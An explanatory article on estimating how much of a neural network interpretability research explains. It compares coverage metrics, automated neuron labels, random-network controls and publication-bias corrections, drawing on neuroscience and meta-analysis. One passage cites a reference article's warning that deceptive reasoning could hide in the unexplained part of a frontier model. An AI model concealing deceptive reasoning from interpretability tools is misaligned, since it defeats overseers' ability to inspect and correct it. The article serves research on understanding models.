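# How much of a neural network is understood: estimating the coverage of interpretability research

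## What "how much is understood" can mean

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its makers can read every number inside it and still not know why it gives one answer rather than another. Interpretability research tries to find out by studying the network's insides. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the internal mechanisms behind particular behaviours. It has produced many careful accounts of single parts, but estimates of how much of a network those accounts cover range from "most neurons" to less than a hundredth of one per cent. Much of that spread probably comes from people measuring different things.

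### The parts of a network

Suppose a language model receives the words "The author of the fourth Gospel is". It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a well-trained model gives "John" one of the highest. To compute these probabilities, the model turns the text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. A layer contains thousands of neurons, simple units that each compute one number, called an activation, from the input they receive. Together a layer's activations form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, layers of neurons (called MLP layers) alternate with attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream.

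Researchers use "component" to mean any part of a network they can study on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head or a feature. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space. For example, one feature could be that the text is about the Bible.

Early work suggested that not every feature has its own neuron, which complicates interpretation. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation became superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. For example, biblical text and password software rarely appear in the same sentence, so a network with too few neurons could spread both across the same neurons and seldom confuse them. Individual neurons would then respond to unrelated things.

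To undo this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a latent. On the Gospel prompt, one active latent might respond to Bible passages in general, though latents don't necessarily match features the network really uses. The rebuilt activations also differ somewhat from the true ones, and this difference is called the reconstruction error. Researchers can also build a replacement model, which is a copy of the network where some of the original parts are replaced by more interpretable ones trained to imitate them. They can then try to trace how "fourth" and "Gospel" lead to "John". A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out one such behaviour.

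Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing a component, or replacing its activation with a neutral value such as zero or the average, and seeing what changes. If the component matters here, "John" becomes less likely. Researchers usually measure the effect with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a body of text. If an ablation cuts the probability of "John" from 0.5 to 0.25, the loss on that token rises from 0.69 to 1.39.

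### Numerator, denominator and weighting

A statement that people understand some percentage of a network is a claim about a fraction. In the simplest case the fraction looks like this:

coverage = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The n items are whatever the speaker chooses to count, such as neurons, behaviours or inputs. The number eᵢ is 1 if item i counts as explained, 0 if it does not, and something in between if it is partly explained. The weight wᵢ is how much the item matters. Changing any of these choices can change the percentage, even if the network and what people know about it stay the same.

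The numerator depends on what counts as an explanation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the prediction towards "John" both in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel and in prompts about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. The neuron fires on two unrelated subjects but adds the same name to the output. An existing automated description of when it fires does not mention John. The neuron therefore counts as explained if the test is whether a description has been written, but not if the description must capture what the neuron does. The choice of test could matter a great deal across a whole model, since Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

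The denominator is harder to establish. Researchers can count neurons exactly, but nobody has a complete list of a large model's features, and if superposition is real there may be far more features than neurons. This uncertainty is part of a dispute that began in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata blames architectural problems that overloaded the later layers, made worse by weak tools, and holds that researchers "can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters". A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, presents neurons as units that people can describe concisely and whose firing they can predict. If that is right, neurons are a natural unit to count, and the denominator is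 known.

Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to an MIT Technology Review article that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position. She expects features to share space in the residual stream, where compression is most needed, but not in the MLP neurons, where interference would create too much noise. On that view, a neuron count is a sound denominator for the MLP neurons but of little use for the residual stream.

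Even people who agree to count neurons can reach opposite impressions. Tigges and colleagues kept only the most strongly active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. In the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B they could keep 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the sub-networks chosen for a token, about 7.8%, and the loss rose by just 2.9%. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, held the permitted rise at 2.9% and repeated the exercise on 23 open models of different sizes. In the Gemma 3 family the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. The number needed went up about twentyfold. Anyone who reports shares will conclude that larger models are easier to read, while the person who has to read the neurons faces twenty times as many. (Both results concern how many neurons matter at once. Whether anybody understands those neurons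 is a further question.)

The estimate also depends on how features are weighted. Counting every feature equally gives one that fires on every comma the same weight as one that fires only on instructions for making a weapon. Weighting by loss gives rare features little weight, because loss is an average over text and a feature that matters on one token in a million barely changes it. Bushnaq (2024) points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that an SAE could capture only half of a model's features, or only a tenth, and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. An SAE that captured a tenth would score 10% if features were counted equally, but close to 100% if they were weighted by loss.

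### Published definitions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, makes the most explicit attempt to standardise these measures. It proposes judging any result on five dimensions. The one closest to coverage is completeness, which is how much of a behaviour the identified components account for, and the survey gives three ways to compute it.

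**Loss recovery** applies to methods such as SAEs that rebuild activations. The researcher puts the rebuilt activations into the network in place of the true ones and measures the loss:

loss recovery = (L_reconstructed − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)

L_ablated is the loss after replacing the activations with values that carry no useful information, such as zeros or averages. If the original loss is 2.0, the ablated loss is 6.0 and the loss with rebuilt activations is 2.4, then loss recovery is (2.4 − 6.0) / (2.0 − 6.0), or 90%.

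**Unexplained variance**, also known as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), skips the network's output and compares activations directly. With h(x) for the true activation vector on input x, ĥ(x) for the rebuilt one, h̄ for the average activation and E for the mean over inputs:

unexplained variance = E‖h(x) − ĥ(x)‖² / E‖h(x) − h̄‖²

A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction. A value of 1 means that the reconstruction does no better than guessing the average every time.

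**Behavioural coverage** is the share of prompts eliciting a behaviour on which ablating the identified components changes the model's score on that behaviour by at least a threshold τ. The researcher has to choose τ, and Barez and colleagues concede that such thresholds may lack theoretical grounding. If an ablation shifts the score by at least 0.1 on 190 of 200 prompts but by at least 1.0 on only 90, coverage is 95% with τ = 0.1 and 45% with τ = 1.0.

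All three measures quantify how much the identified components account for, but identifying a component is not the same as explaining it. If the identified component is the entire layer, the reconstruction is the layer itself, so unexplained variance is 0 and loss recovery is 100%. Behavioural coverage will also be high, because ablating a whole layer will disturb most outputs. Since all three scores can be high without anyone understanding the layer, they are meaningful only alongside evidence that the descriptions of the components are good.

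Barez and colleagues put that evidence under a separate dimension, human interpretability. One of its measures is explanation utility, which is how much more often people correctly predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with the explanation than without it. If people are right 70% of the time with it and 55% without, the utility is 15 percentage points. Explanation utility is closer to what most people mean by understanding, but it is slow and expensive to measure, which may be why percentages based on variance and loss are much more common.

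### One layer, four answers

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and researchers have written good descriptions of 60 of them. How much of the layer do they understand?

| What they count | How they weight it | Explained | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a good description | Every neuron equally | 60% | 40% |
| Variance of the activations | Neurons by how much they vary | 85% | 15% |
| Performance with the other 40 neurons ablated | Every test question equally | 40% | 60% |
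| Inputs on which they can give a clear account of the answer | Every input equally | 25% | 75% |

The figures are consistent because the 60 described neurons each carry about 1.4% of the variance, while the 40 undescribed neurons each carry under 0.4%. If the researchers keep the true activations of the 60 and replace each of the others with its average, the unexplained variance in Barez and colleagues' formula is exactly 15%.

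Weakly active neurons can still determine a network's answer. Perhaps the strongly active ones establish that the prompt is about the Bible and calls for a person's name, while a few weakly active ones determine whether the name is John or Luke. If the intact network answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly, and 32 once the undescribed neurons are ablated, Barez and colleagues would call 32/80, or 40%, the sufficiency of the described neurons. If the network instead answers 10 correctly when the 60 described neurons are ablated, it has lost 70 of its 80 correct answers, which gives a necessity score of 87.5%. Both percentages fairly measure how much performance depends on the same 60 neurons. They differ because neurons work together. The simple weighted fraction above doesn't work here because performance that depends on a combination of neurons can't be split into shares that add up to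 100%.

The last row is the lowest because explaining a whole answer requires a description of every part that produced it. If an answer ran through three neurons, and each had an independent 60% chance of having a description, the chance that all three had one would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. With five neurons it would be under 8%. Coverage of parts can therefore be good while coverage of behaviour is poor, and the gap widens as the behaviour gets more complicated.

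All four answers are valid, so a press release could report 85% and a critic 25% for the same layer.

### Where "less than 5%" comes from

People do quote percentages for real models, usually without this detail. Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an online reference article edited in January 2026, states that current techniques explain "less than 5% of frontier model computations" (frontier models are the most capable of their time). The article repeats the figure in its summary, its assessment table and its list of limitations. It also builds on the figure, warning that deceptive reasoning could hide in the other 95% and describing an optimistic scenario in which coverage passes 50% by 2028.

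Longterm Wiki gives no calculation for the "less than 5%" figure, does not say which model it concerns and does not define a unit of computation. The link next to it in the table supports a different statement, that Google DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority. Another copy of the article, also titled *Mechanistic Interpretability*, has the figure with no citation beside it. That copy puts the number of interpretable features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at over 34 million in its text and at 10,000 to 100,000 in its summary table. The two counts differ by a factor of at least 340, yet "less than 5%" appears next to both, which suggests that nobody derived it from a count of features. The figure looks like an informal impression expressed as a measurement, though the impression may well be reasonable.

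Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gave a much lower bound than 5%. According to the summary in *Media Monitor*, which doesn't give a derivation either, he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. The bounds differ by a factor of 500 but could both be true, since anything below 0.01% is also below 5%. Neither strictly contradicts Cammarata's "most neurons" claim, which is about what researchers *can* understand. According to inneratom-ai, the figure supporting that claim is that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, where each neuron has two poles, one for positive and one for negative activations. Anthropic gave no percentage for its own method of tracing computation inside its model Claude, but said that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only "a fraction of the total computation".

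One can imagine a real derivation of "less than 5%". Researchers would choose a model and a large sample of text, including the long chains of reasoning that take up much of current models' computation. They would pick a unit, say the effect of each neuron and attention head on the loss at each token, and a rule for dividing up effects that depend on several components at once. They would also need a test for explanations, such as whether a description predicts the component's activations on text that its author had not seen. The coverage figure would be the share of the total effect that comes from components whose descriptions pass. Other researchers could recompute it on different text to see how much it changed.

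## How many components have an accurate description

About twenty years ago, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated how much of the primary visual cortex, or V1, anyone could account for. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Researchers had studied it intensively for some forty years, but Olshausen and Field concluded that about 85% of its function was still unexplained. The same calculation works for a language model, except that researchers can now give every neuron a description, and the uncertainty is about how many of those descriptions are accurate.

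### The 15% estimate for the visual cortex

Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, multiplied two numbers:

share understood ≈ share of neurons studied × share of their variance explained ≈ 0.4 × (0.3 to 0.4) ≈ 0.12 to 0.16

The 0.4, which Olshausen called generous, is a rough estimate of the fraction of V1 neurons that experimenters had sampled properly. They traditionally found neurons by lowering an electrode into the cortex and waiting for one to fire, which tends to miss neurons that rarely fire. Olshausen estimated that 5–10% of neurons gave signals too small to pick up, another 5–10% did not respond to the test images, and 50–60% fired too rarely. If these problems are independent, between 32% and 45% of neurons have none of them.

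The 0.3 to 0.4 comes from attempts to predict how the studied neurons fire when an animal sees natural scenes. In the standard model, each neuron has a receptive field, which is a set of weights for the points of an image. The model multiplies the brightness of each point by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a firing rate. If a neuron's real firing rate has a variance of 100 and the model's errors have a variance of 65, the model explains 35% of the variance.

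Carandini, Demb and colleagues, in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, reviewed such models in 2005, and Olshausen used his part of the review to set out five problems behind the gap. One is the biased sampling that comes from hunting with electrodes. Another is biased stimuli. Experimenters mostly used spots, bars and striped patterns, and in a nonlinear system the responses to simple patterns don't determine the response to a combination of them. They can't try everything either, because a patch of 8 × 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey allows 2³⁸⁴ different images, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰. Olshausen also complained of biased theories. Neuroscientists are under pressure to tell a tidy story, so they tend to show where a theory fits and leave out where it fails. (Interpretability researchers face the same temptation with attempts that come to nothing.)

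The fourth problem is context. Olshausen estimated that roughly 60–80% of the response variance of a neuron in V1's main input layer depends on something other than the signal relayed from the eyes, and recording one neuron at a time reveals little about these other influences. The last problem, which Olshausen called ecological deviance, is that neurons depart from the standard model when the animal sees natural scenes. The models miss some bursts of firing altogether, and Olshausen doubted that small adjustments would fix this.

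### Does the multiplication hold up?

Multiplying the two numbers sets the explained variance to zero for every unstudied neuron. Let a be the share of variance that the models explain in the studied neurons, and b the share they would explain in the unstudied ones. Coverage is then 0.4a + 0.6b. If a is 0.35 and b is zero, coverage is 14%. If the standard model worked just as well on the quiet, unstudied neurons, coverage would be 35%. The 15% is therefore the share supported by evidence, and the share that the models captured could have been more than twice as large.

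The calculation also gives every neuron equal weight, although the missing ones are mostly missing because they seldom fire. Olshausen's slides include an exponential distribution of firing rates, in which a few neurons are very active and many are nearly silent. Under that distribution, the busiest 40% of neurons produce about 77% of all spikes (the electrical pulses by which neurons signal). Weighting neurons by spikes would therefore give 0.77 × 0.35, or 27%. That weighting may not be fairer, because a rare spike quite possibly carries more information than a common one.

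Then there is noise. A cortical neuron that receives the same image twice will fire somewhat differently each time, and no model of its response to images can predict the difference. Jack Gallant, another contributor to the review, reported that one model predicted about 20% of the total variance in V1 responses to simulated natural vision. In a later study, Gallant and a colleague measured the noise and found that a related model predicted about 40% of the explainable variance, which is the part that someone with a perfect model could predict. Multiplied by 0.4, the two results give 8% and 16%. (Some of the difference may come from the change of model.)

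Olshausen's slides cite evidence that ongoing activity in the surrounding population can account for 80% of the variance in a single neuron's responses. If so, much of the apparent noise in a recording of one neuron is the influence of its neighbours, and a full account of V1 would have to include it. That would weaken the argument for the higher figure, which is that it seems unfair to count noise as ignorance.

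Researchers who study language models do not need this argument, because running the same text through a model twice gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. In principle, they could explain all of the variance.

A later, much larger survey is relevant to Olshausen's worry about the neurons that electrodes miss. Saskia de Vries of the Allen Institute for Brain Science and her colleagues analysed recordings from nearly 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice shown simple patterns, photographs and film clips. According to Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work The Way We Thought*, less than 10% of the neurons responded as the textbook model predicts. About two-thirds of the others responded reliably to something, but in more specialised ways than the model allows. The rest, close to 30% of the whole sample, did not respond reliably to anything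 in the experiment.

This looks like good support for Olshausen, since de Vries said that the cells in the classic studies turned out to be a very small fraction of the cortex. But it doesn't mean that less than 10% is understood, because the survey counted only neurons that fit one theory. A neuron that responds reliably in some other way may have a good description that nobody has written yet. The researchers also noted that the textbook model came from cats and primates, whose vision differs from that of mice.

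### A label for every neuron

Researchers can record every neuron in a language model on any text. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to write a short label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. In Olshausen's terms, the share of neurons studied was now 100%, so how much was understood depended on the quality of the labels.

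To label a neuron, researchers give an "explainer" model some text and the neuron's activation on each token, then ask for a short account of what makes the neuron fire (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). One such label, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, is "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

To score the label, researchers have a model guess, from the label alone, how strongly the neuron fires on each token of a passage. The score measures how well the guesses match the actual activations, and the most familiar such measure is correlation. Suppose the neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 9, 3 and 0, and the guesses are 0, 2, 8, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.89. Squaring it gives the share of variance in the activations that a straight-line fit to the guesses would explain, here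 78%.

OpenAI found that over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, had labels that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

The 0.3% figure is strict in the same way as Olshausen's 15%, because a label that scores 0.79 gets no credit. Partial credit can change the total a lot. If all the remaining labels had a correlation of only 0.2 with the truth, each would explain 4% of its neuron's variance, and average coverage would be about 4%, which is still low.

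The method also worked less well on larger models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to explain. Vision researchers had seen a similar decline along the visual pathway. In the 2005 review, standard models explained about 80% of the variance in some retinal neurons (with artificial flicker as the stimulus), but only about 10% of the explainable variance in V4, which comes after V1.

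Labelling has become very cheap since 2023. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million SAE latents from GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 (less than a tenth of a cent per label) or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with around $200,000 for earlier methods. Labelling a large number of latents is therefore no longer much of an achievement in itself, and a second training run on the same layer can produce a different set of latents to label.

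By October 2026 the claims about neurons had become far bolder too. Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea for the 2023 project according to Bills and colleagues, was by then arguing that researchers can understand most neurons even in very large models, on the grounds that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. This figure is not comparable with the 0.3% from 2023, because the two measure different things. A score of 0.8 means that GPT-4 found a label and that a model could predict the neuron's activations from it, while "one main job" means that a short label should exist. Counting poles also raises the percentage, because a neuron with one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative counts as two items with one job each. Measuring the progress would require scoring both sets of labels in the same way.

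### When the concept is there and the unit is silent

The usual way to check a label by hand is to read the passages on which the neuron or latent fires and see whether they fit. This can make a poor label look accurate, because it leaves out passages that fit the label but on which the neuron or latent doesn't fire. Suppose a collection has 100 passages about neuroscience, and a latent fires on 20 passages, 19 of them about neuroscience. The latent did not fire on 81 of the neuroscience passages, but someone who read only the 20 would conclude that "neuroscience" is an excellent label.

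Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) names the two quantities specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is the probability that the concept is present given that the latent fires, which is 95% in this example. Statisticians would call this precision, and "specificity" means something else in medicine. Sensitivity is the probability that the latent fires given that the concept is present, which is 19% here. Sensitivity is much harder to measure because it requires finding the passages where the concept appears, including those where the latent does not fire.

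Anthropic's researchers used Claude for that search. They took four latents featured in an earlier study of Claude 3 Sonnet, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for how relevant the concept was. Different versions of Claude mostly agreed on such ratings, and human spot checks supported them. The researchers kept the snippets that scored 9 or 10, and counted a latent as having detected its concept if it was active anywhere in the snippet. They could not test the Golden Gate Bridge latent because the concept appeared too rarely.

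The other three latents did not fire on most of the snippets. Claude had given a rating of 10 to a technical passage about nerve fibres growing through scar tissue, but the brain-science latent did not fire on it at all. The tourist-attraction latent did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat. The three latents ranked somewhere in the top 0.1–10% of the dictionary for sensitivity to their concepts, so they were better than typical latents but far from the most sensitive.

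The most sensitive latents tended to be harder to label. The one that responded to the most brain-science snippets seemed to be about experimental methods in studies of human subjects, and the researchers couldn't interpret the most sensitive one for transit infrastructure. Tourist attractions was the only concept for which they found a latent with a sensible description that fired on every snippet rated 9 or above. That latent responds to the history of such places, and it too missed some snippets when they lowered the threshold. Anthropic asked readers to treat these results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. They cover three concepts in one model, so they can't provide a general rate, but they do show that a showcased label with good specificity can have poor sensitivity.

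The finding matters for any count of described components, because people tend to take a label such as "brain sciences" to mean both that the latent fires on little else and that it is where the network registers brain sciences. Anthropic's evidence indicates that the second claim was wrong for all three latents.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tests OpenAI's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. A label passes the first test only if the neuron fires on all the inputs that refer to the concept and on no others. A second test checks whether the neuron has the effect its label suggests, by changing the neuron's activation and seeing whether the model then behaves as if the concept had changed. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

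OpenAI had similarly warned that its labels covered only what makes a neuron fire, not what effect the firing has. A neuron that fires on full stops might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might help count sentences. The Llama neuron that makes "John" more likely in both biblical and password-cracking contexts is a real example, since its existing label left out the name.

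### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where activity appeared to track the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for how many would succeed by chance.

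*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, with a randomly weighted network as the equivalent of the salmon. Such a network has learned nothing, yet the paper lists many methods that produce plausible explanations of one. SAEs are on the list because Heap and colleagues (2025) found apparently interpretable latents even in transformers with random weights.

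Even a network with random weights produces different activations for different words. An SAE trained on those activations could well have a latent that fires on the word "Bible", and the label "fires on the word Bible" would be correct. But the label doesn't show that training produced the latent or that the network uses it. A high rate of accurate labels is therefore weak evidence that anyone has understood what a network learned.

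Méloux and colleagues propose a straightforward control. Researchers should run the same method on a set of randomised copies of the network and compute

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of randomised copies)

A small p means a random network would rarely have produced the finding. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so the real network has to beat all of them to pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

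A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property off a layer's activations. If a probe succeeds, people often say that the layer represents the property, which amounts to a label for the whole layer. Researchers tested this by training probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using BERT, an older language model, and 20 random versions of it. The probes on BERT did much better than guessing at every layer. But they didn't do significantly better than the probes on the random versions at any layer, though the later layers showed a trend in that direction.

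The results for parts of speech were more encouraging. Probes on the middle layers of the real BERT still beat those on the random versions, though by a smaller margin than the comparison with guessing had suggested. A third experiment probed a small model, Pythia-160m, for the locations of places around the world. It randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the table that turns each token into its initial vector. The embeddings already contained some geographic information, but by the final layers the real model clearly did better than the random ones.

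The control can evidently reject some findings and keep others, but these experiments tested probes, and the rejection rate for neuron or latent labels could be quite different. Suppose 70% of a trained network's latents had labels that passed some test, and 50% of the latents from a randomised copy did too. The 70% figure would overstate how much the labels reveal about what the network learned. The 20-point difference would probably understate it, because the trained network may use facts about its input that a random network only passes along.

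Méloux and colleagues consider even this control a very low bar. Their deeper objection is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same data equally well, so researchers cannot tell which is right. They cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who found that single neurons in BERT can spuriously appear to encode a concept. Biased stimuli cause the same problem here as in V1. A neuron that fires on films in a collection of reviews might fire on something else in legal documents, and even a label's perfect fit to the reviews would not reveal this.

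### The case for automated labels

One reply from people who work on automated labels is that the early scores reflected early tools. OpenAI raised its scores by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its labels, by using stronger models as explainers, and by training the explained model with different activation functions. In 2023 GPT-4 still wrote worse labels than people did, but EleutherAI later found that labels from language models were similar to human ones, and today's models are far stronger than the ones it used. This largely answers the complaint that machines write bad labels. It does less to address sensitivity, because people and models that read only the passages on which a unit fired will both overlook the passages on which it was silent.

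Anthropic explains low sensitivity by saying that latents work in groups. For snippets that the brain-science latent missed, its researchers could often find other latents that plausibly covered them, such as one that fires very close to the word "brain". If a concept belongs to a family of latents, the low sensitivity of one member is weak evidence of how well the SAE as a whole captures the concept. But if this explanation were complete, the researchers should have been able to account for every clear instance of a concept with some combination of interpretable latents, and they acknowledged that they could not fully do so.

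The same defence could apply to labels that fail the causal tests. If many neurons carry a concept together, changing one of them will have little effect even when its label is right. Méloux and colleagues mention a related finding by McGrath and colleagues (2023), who removed components that mattered to a behaviour and found that the behaviour continued because other components took over. If this defence holds, many labels that fail the tests could still be correct. But we would then learn little about how the network produces its answers from the percentage of neurons with correct labels, because the network would produce them through combinations of neurons that nobody has labelled.

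The best argument for labels may turn out to be their low cost, which makes proper controls affordable. At EleutherAI's price, labelling the latents of 20 randomised copies of GPT-2 would cost about $26,000, excluding SAE training. A few years earlier, a single set of labels with no control would have cost several times as much.

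## Unreported failures and the file-drawer calculation

Automated labelling gives every neuron a score, including the ones it fails on. In most interpretability research, by contrast, a researcher picks a behaviour, looks for the circuit behind it, and writes a paper if the search goes well. If it goes badly, there may be no record that anyone tried. Someone who reads 40 successful case studies therefore can't tell whether they came from 50 attempts or 500.

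Other sciences have the same problem with unreported failures. When an effect doesn't exist, about 5% of studies will still find it by chance at the usual threshold for statistical significance. *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes an extreme case in which journals contain only those 5%, while the other 95% sit unpublished in file drawers.

### Rosenthal's fail-safe number

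Rosenthal responded by calculating how many unseen studies it would take to overturn a published finding. The calculation starts from each study's Z value, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If there is no effect, Z varies around zero and exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time. The combined Z of k studies is the sum of their Z values divided by √k. Ten studies whose Z values sum to 20 have a combined Z of 20/√10, or 6.3, far above the 1.645 threshold.

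Now suppose that file drawers hold another N studies whose Z values average zero. They add nothing to the sum, but they raise the divisor to √(k + N). Setting the combined Z equal to 1.645 and solving for N gives the fail-safe number:

N = (sum of Z)² / 2.706 − k

The 2.706 is 1.645 squared. For the ten studies, N is 400/2.706 − 10, or about 138. Rosenthal suggested that publication bias was unlikely to be a problem if N exceeded 5k + 10, which is 60 here, so the finding looks safe. The fail-safe number was the second most common check for publication bias in both psychology and ecology, according to *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* (Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos, 2014).

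The finding may not be safe, because the formula assumes that the hidden studies have an average Z of zero. If journals accept only studies with a Z above 1.645 and there is no real effect, the hidden studies have an average Z of about −0.11. Fragkos and colleagues give Iyengar and Greenhouse's version of the formula, which allows for this. It cuts the number of hidden studies needed from 138 to about 59, just under Rosenthal's threshold.

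In the extreme case, suppose researchers run 200 studies of an effect that doesn't exist. About ten will pass the threshold by luck, and their Z values will average about 2.06 and sum to about 21, almost exactly as in the example above. By the formula, the finding would count as robust even though about 190 failed studies went unreported. *Publication Bias and File-drawer Problem* (2008) traces this objection back to 1978 and endorses its strongest form, that the formula's central assumption conflicts with the definition of publication bias.

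Another standard criticism, which matters more for interpretability, is that a large fail-safe number is evidence that an effect isn't zero but doesn't measure its size. Few people doubt that researchers can sometimes find the mechanism behind a behaviour, but we don't know how often they succeed when they try. One genuine success rules out a success rate of zero, however many failures are unreported, but it doesn't rule out any other rate.

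### Estimating a success rate from a biased record

A selection model is better suited to this. It starts with the reported results and corrects for the chance that each kind of result gets reported. Suppose the literature contains 36 reported successes and 4 reported failures, an apparent success rate of 90%. (These numbers are invented.) Suppose also that researchers report a success with probability 0.8 and a failure with probability 0.1. Then:

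successes = 36 / 0.8 = 45

failures = 4 / 0.1 = 40

success rate = 45 / (45 + 40) = 53%

The answer is sensitive to the assumed probabilities. If researchers report failures with probability 0.2, the success rate is 69%. If they report them with probability 0.05, it is 36%. Only the ratio of the two probabilities affects the rate. With s reported successes, f reported failures, and successes r times likelier to appear than failures:

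success rate = s / (s + r × f)

Halving both probabilities to 0.4 and 0.05 would double the estimated number of attempts to 170 but leave the success rate at 53%.

Luck also affects the estimate when few failures are reported. If there were really 40 failures, each with a 10% chance of being reported, it would not be surprising to see two or six reported. The estimated success rate would be 69% with two and 43% with six. With no reported failures, the formula gives 100% whatever the ratio, which is clearly wrong. There could still be 28 unreported failures, since the chance of all 28 going unreported would be 0.9²⁸, or about 5%.

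Published results alone are generally not enough to estimate the reporting probabilities. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) proves that the distribution of published test statistics can't put an upper limit on how severe selective reporting is. In one of its examples, a third of the reported results have the opposite sign from the true effect, yet the distribution is identical to the one honest reporting would produce. The probabilities must come from another source, such as a setting where researchers know what people attempted.

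### How strongly other fields favour successes

Psychology has such a setting in registered reports, where a journal reviews the plan for a study and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. If the true success rate were 44% in both groups, a success would have to be about 31 times as likely as a failure to appear in the ordinary literature.

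That estimate probably overstates how often failures go unreported. Some failures may have been published as successes after researchers tried several analyses, and Scheel and colleagues mention the resulting inflated error rates as a possible factor alongside publication bias. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they have more reason to doubt.

A study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation suggests a much lower ratio. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) reports that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) adds that strong results were 60 percentage points more likely to be written up. Together these figures imply write-up rates of about 93% for strong results and 33% for null results, a ratio of 2.8. Journals then filter what researchers submit, so the ratio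 for published papers could differ.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews work in a field closer to interpretability, the use of neural networks to solve the equations that describe fluids, usually with the aim of solving them faster than standard methods do. Of 82 articles that compared speed or computation required, 76 claimed to beat the standard method. In a separate random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results, none mentioned only negative results.

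They also found a natural experiment. One popular technique is known to be slower than standard methods, so its users have an unfavourable speed comparison to report. Only 5 of the 60 articles using that technique (8%) gave the comparison in the abstract, and only 7 gave it anywhere. Of the 76 articles with a favourable comparison, 61 (80%) gave it in the abstract. The ratio of the two percentages is about 9.6, close to the 8 in the invented example. This ratio measures how selectively authors report results within published articles, so it doesn't count abandoned projects.

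Applying these ratios to the same 36 successes and 4 failures gives very different answers:

| Source of the ratio | How many times likelier successes are to appear | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No selective reporting | 1 | 90% |
| Write-up of funded experiments (Lee; Chauhan) | 2.8 | 76% |
| Invented example | 8 | 53% |
| Speed comparisons in abstracts (McGreivy and Hakim) | 9.6 | 48% |
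| Ordinary papers against registered reports (Scheel and colleagues) | 31 | 23% |

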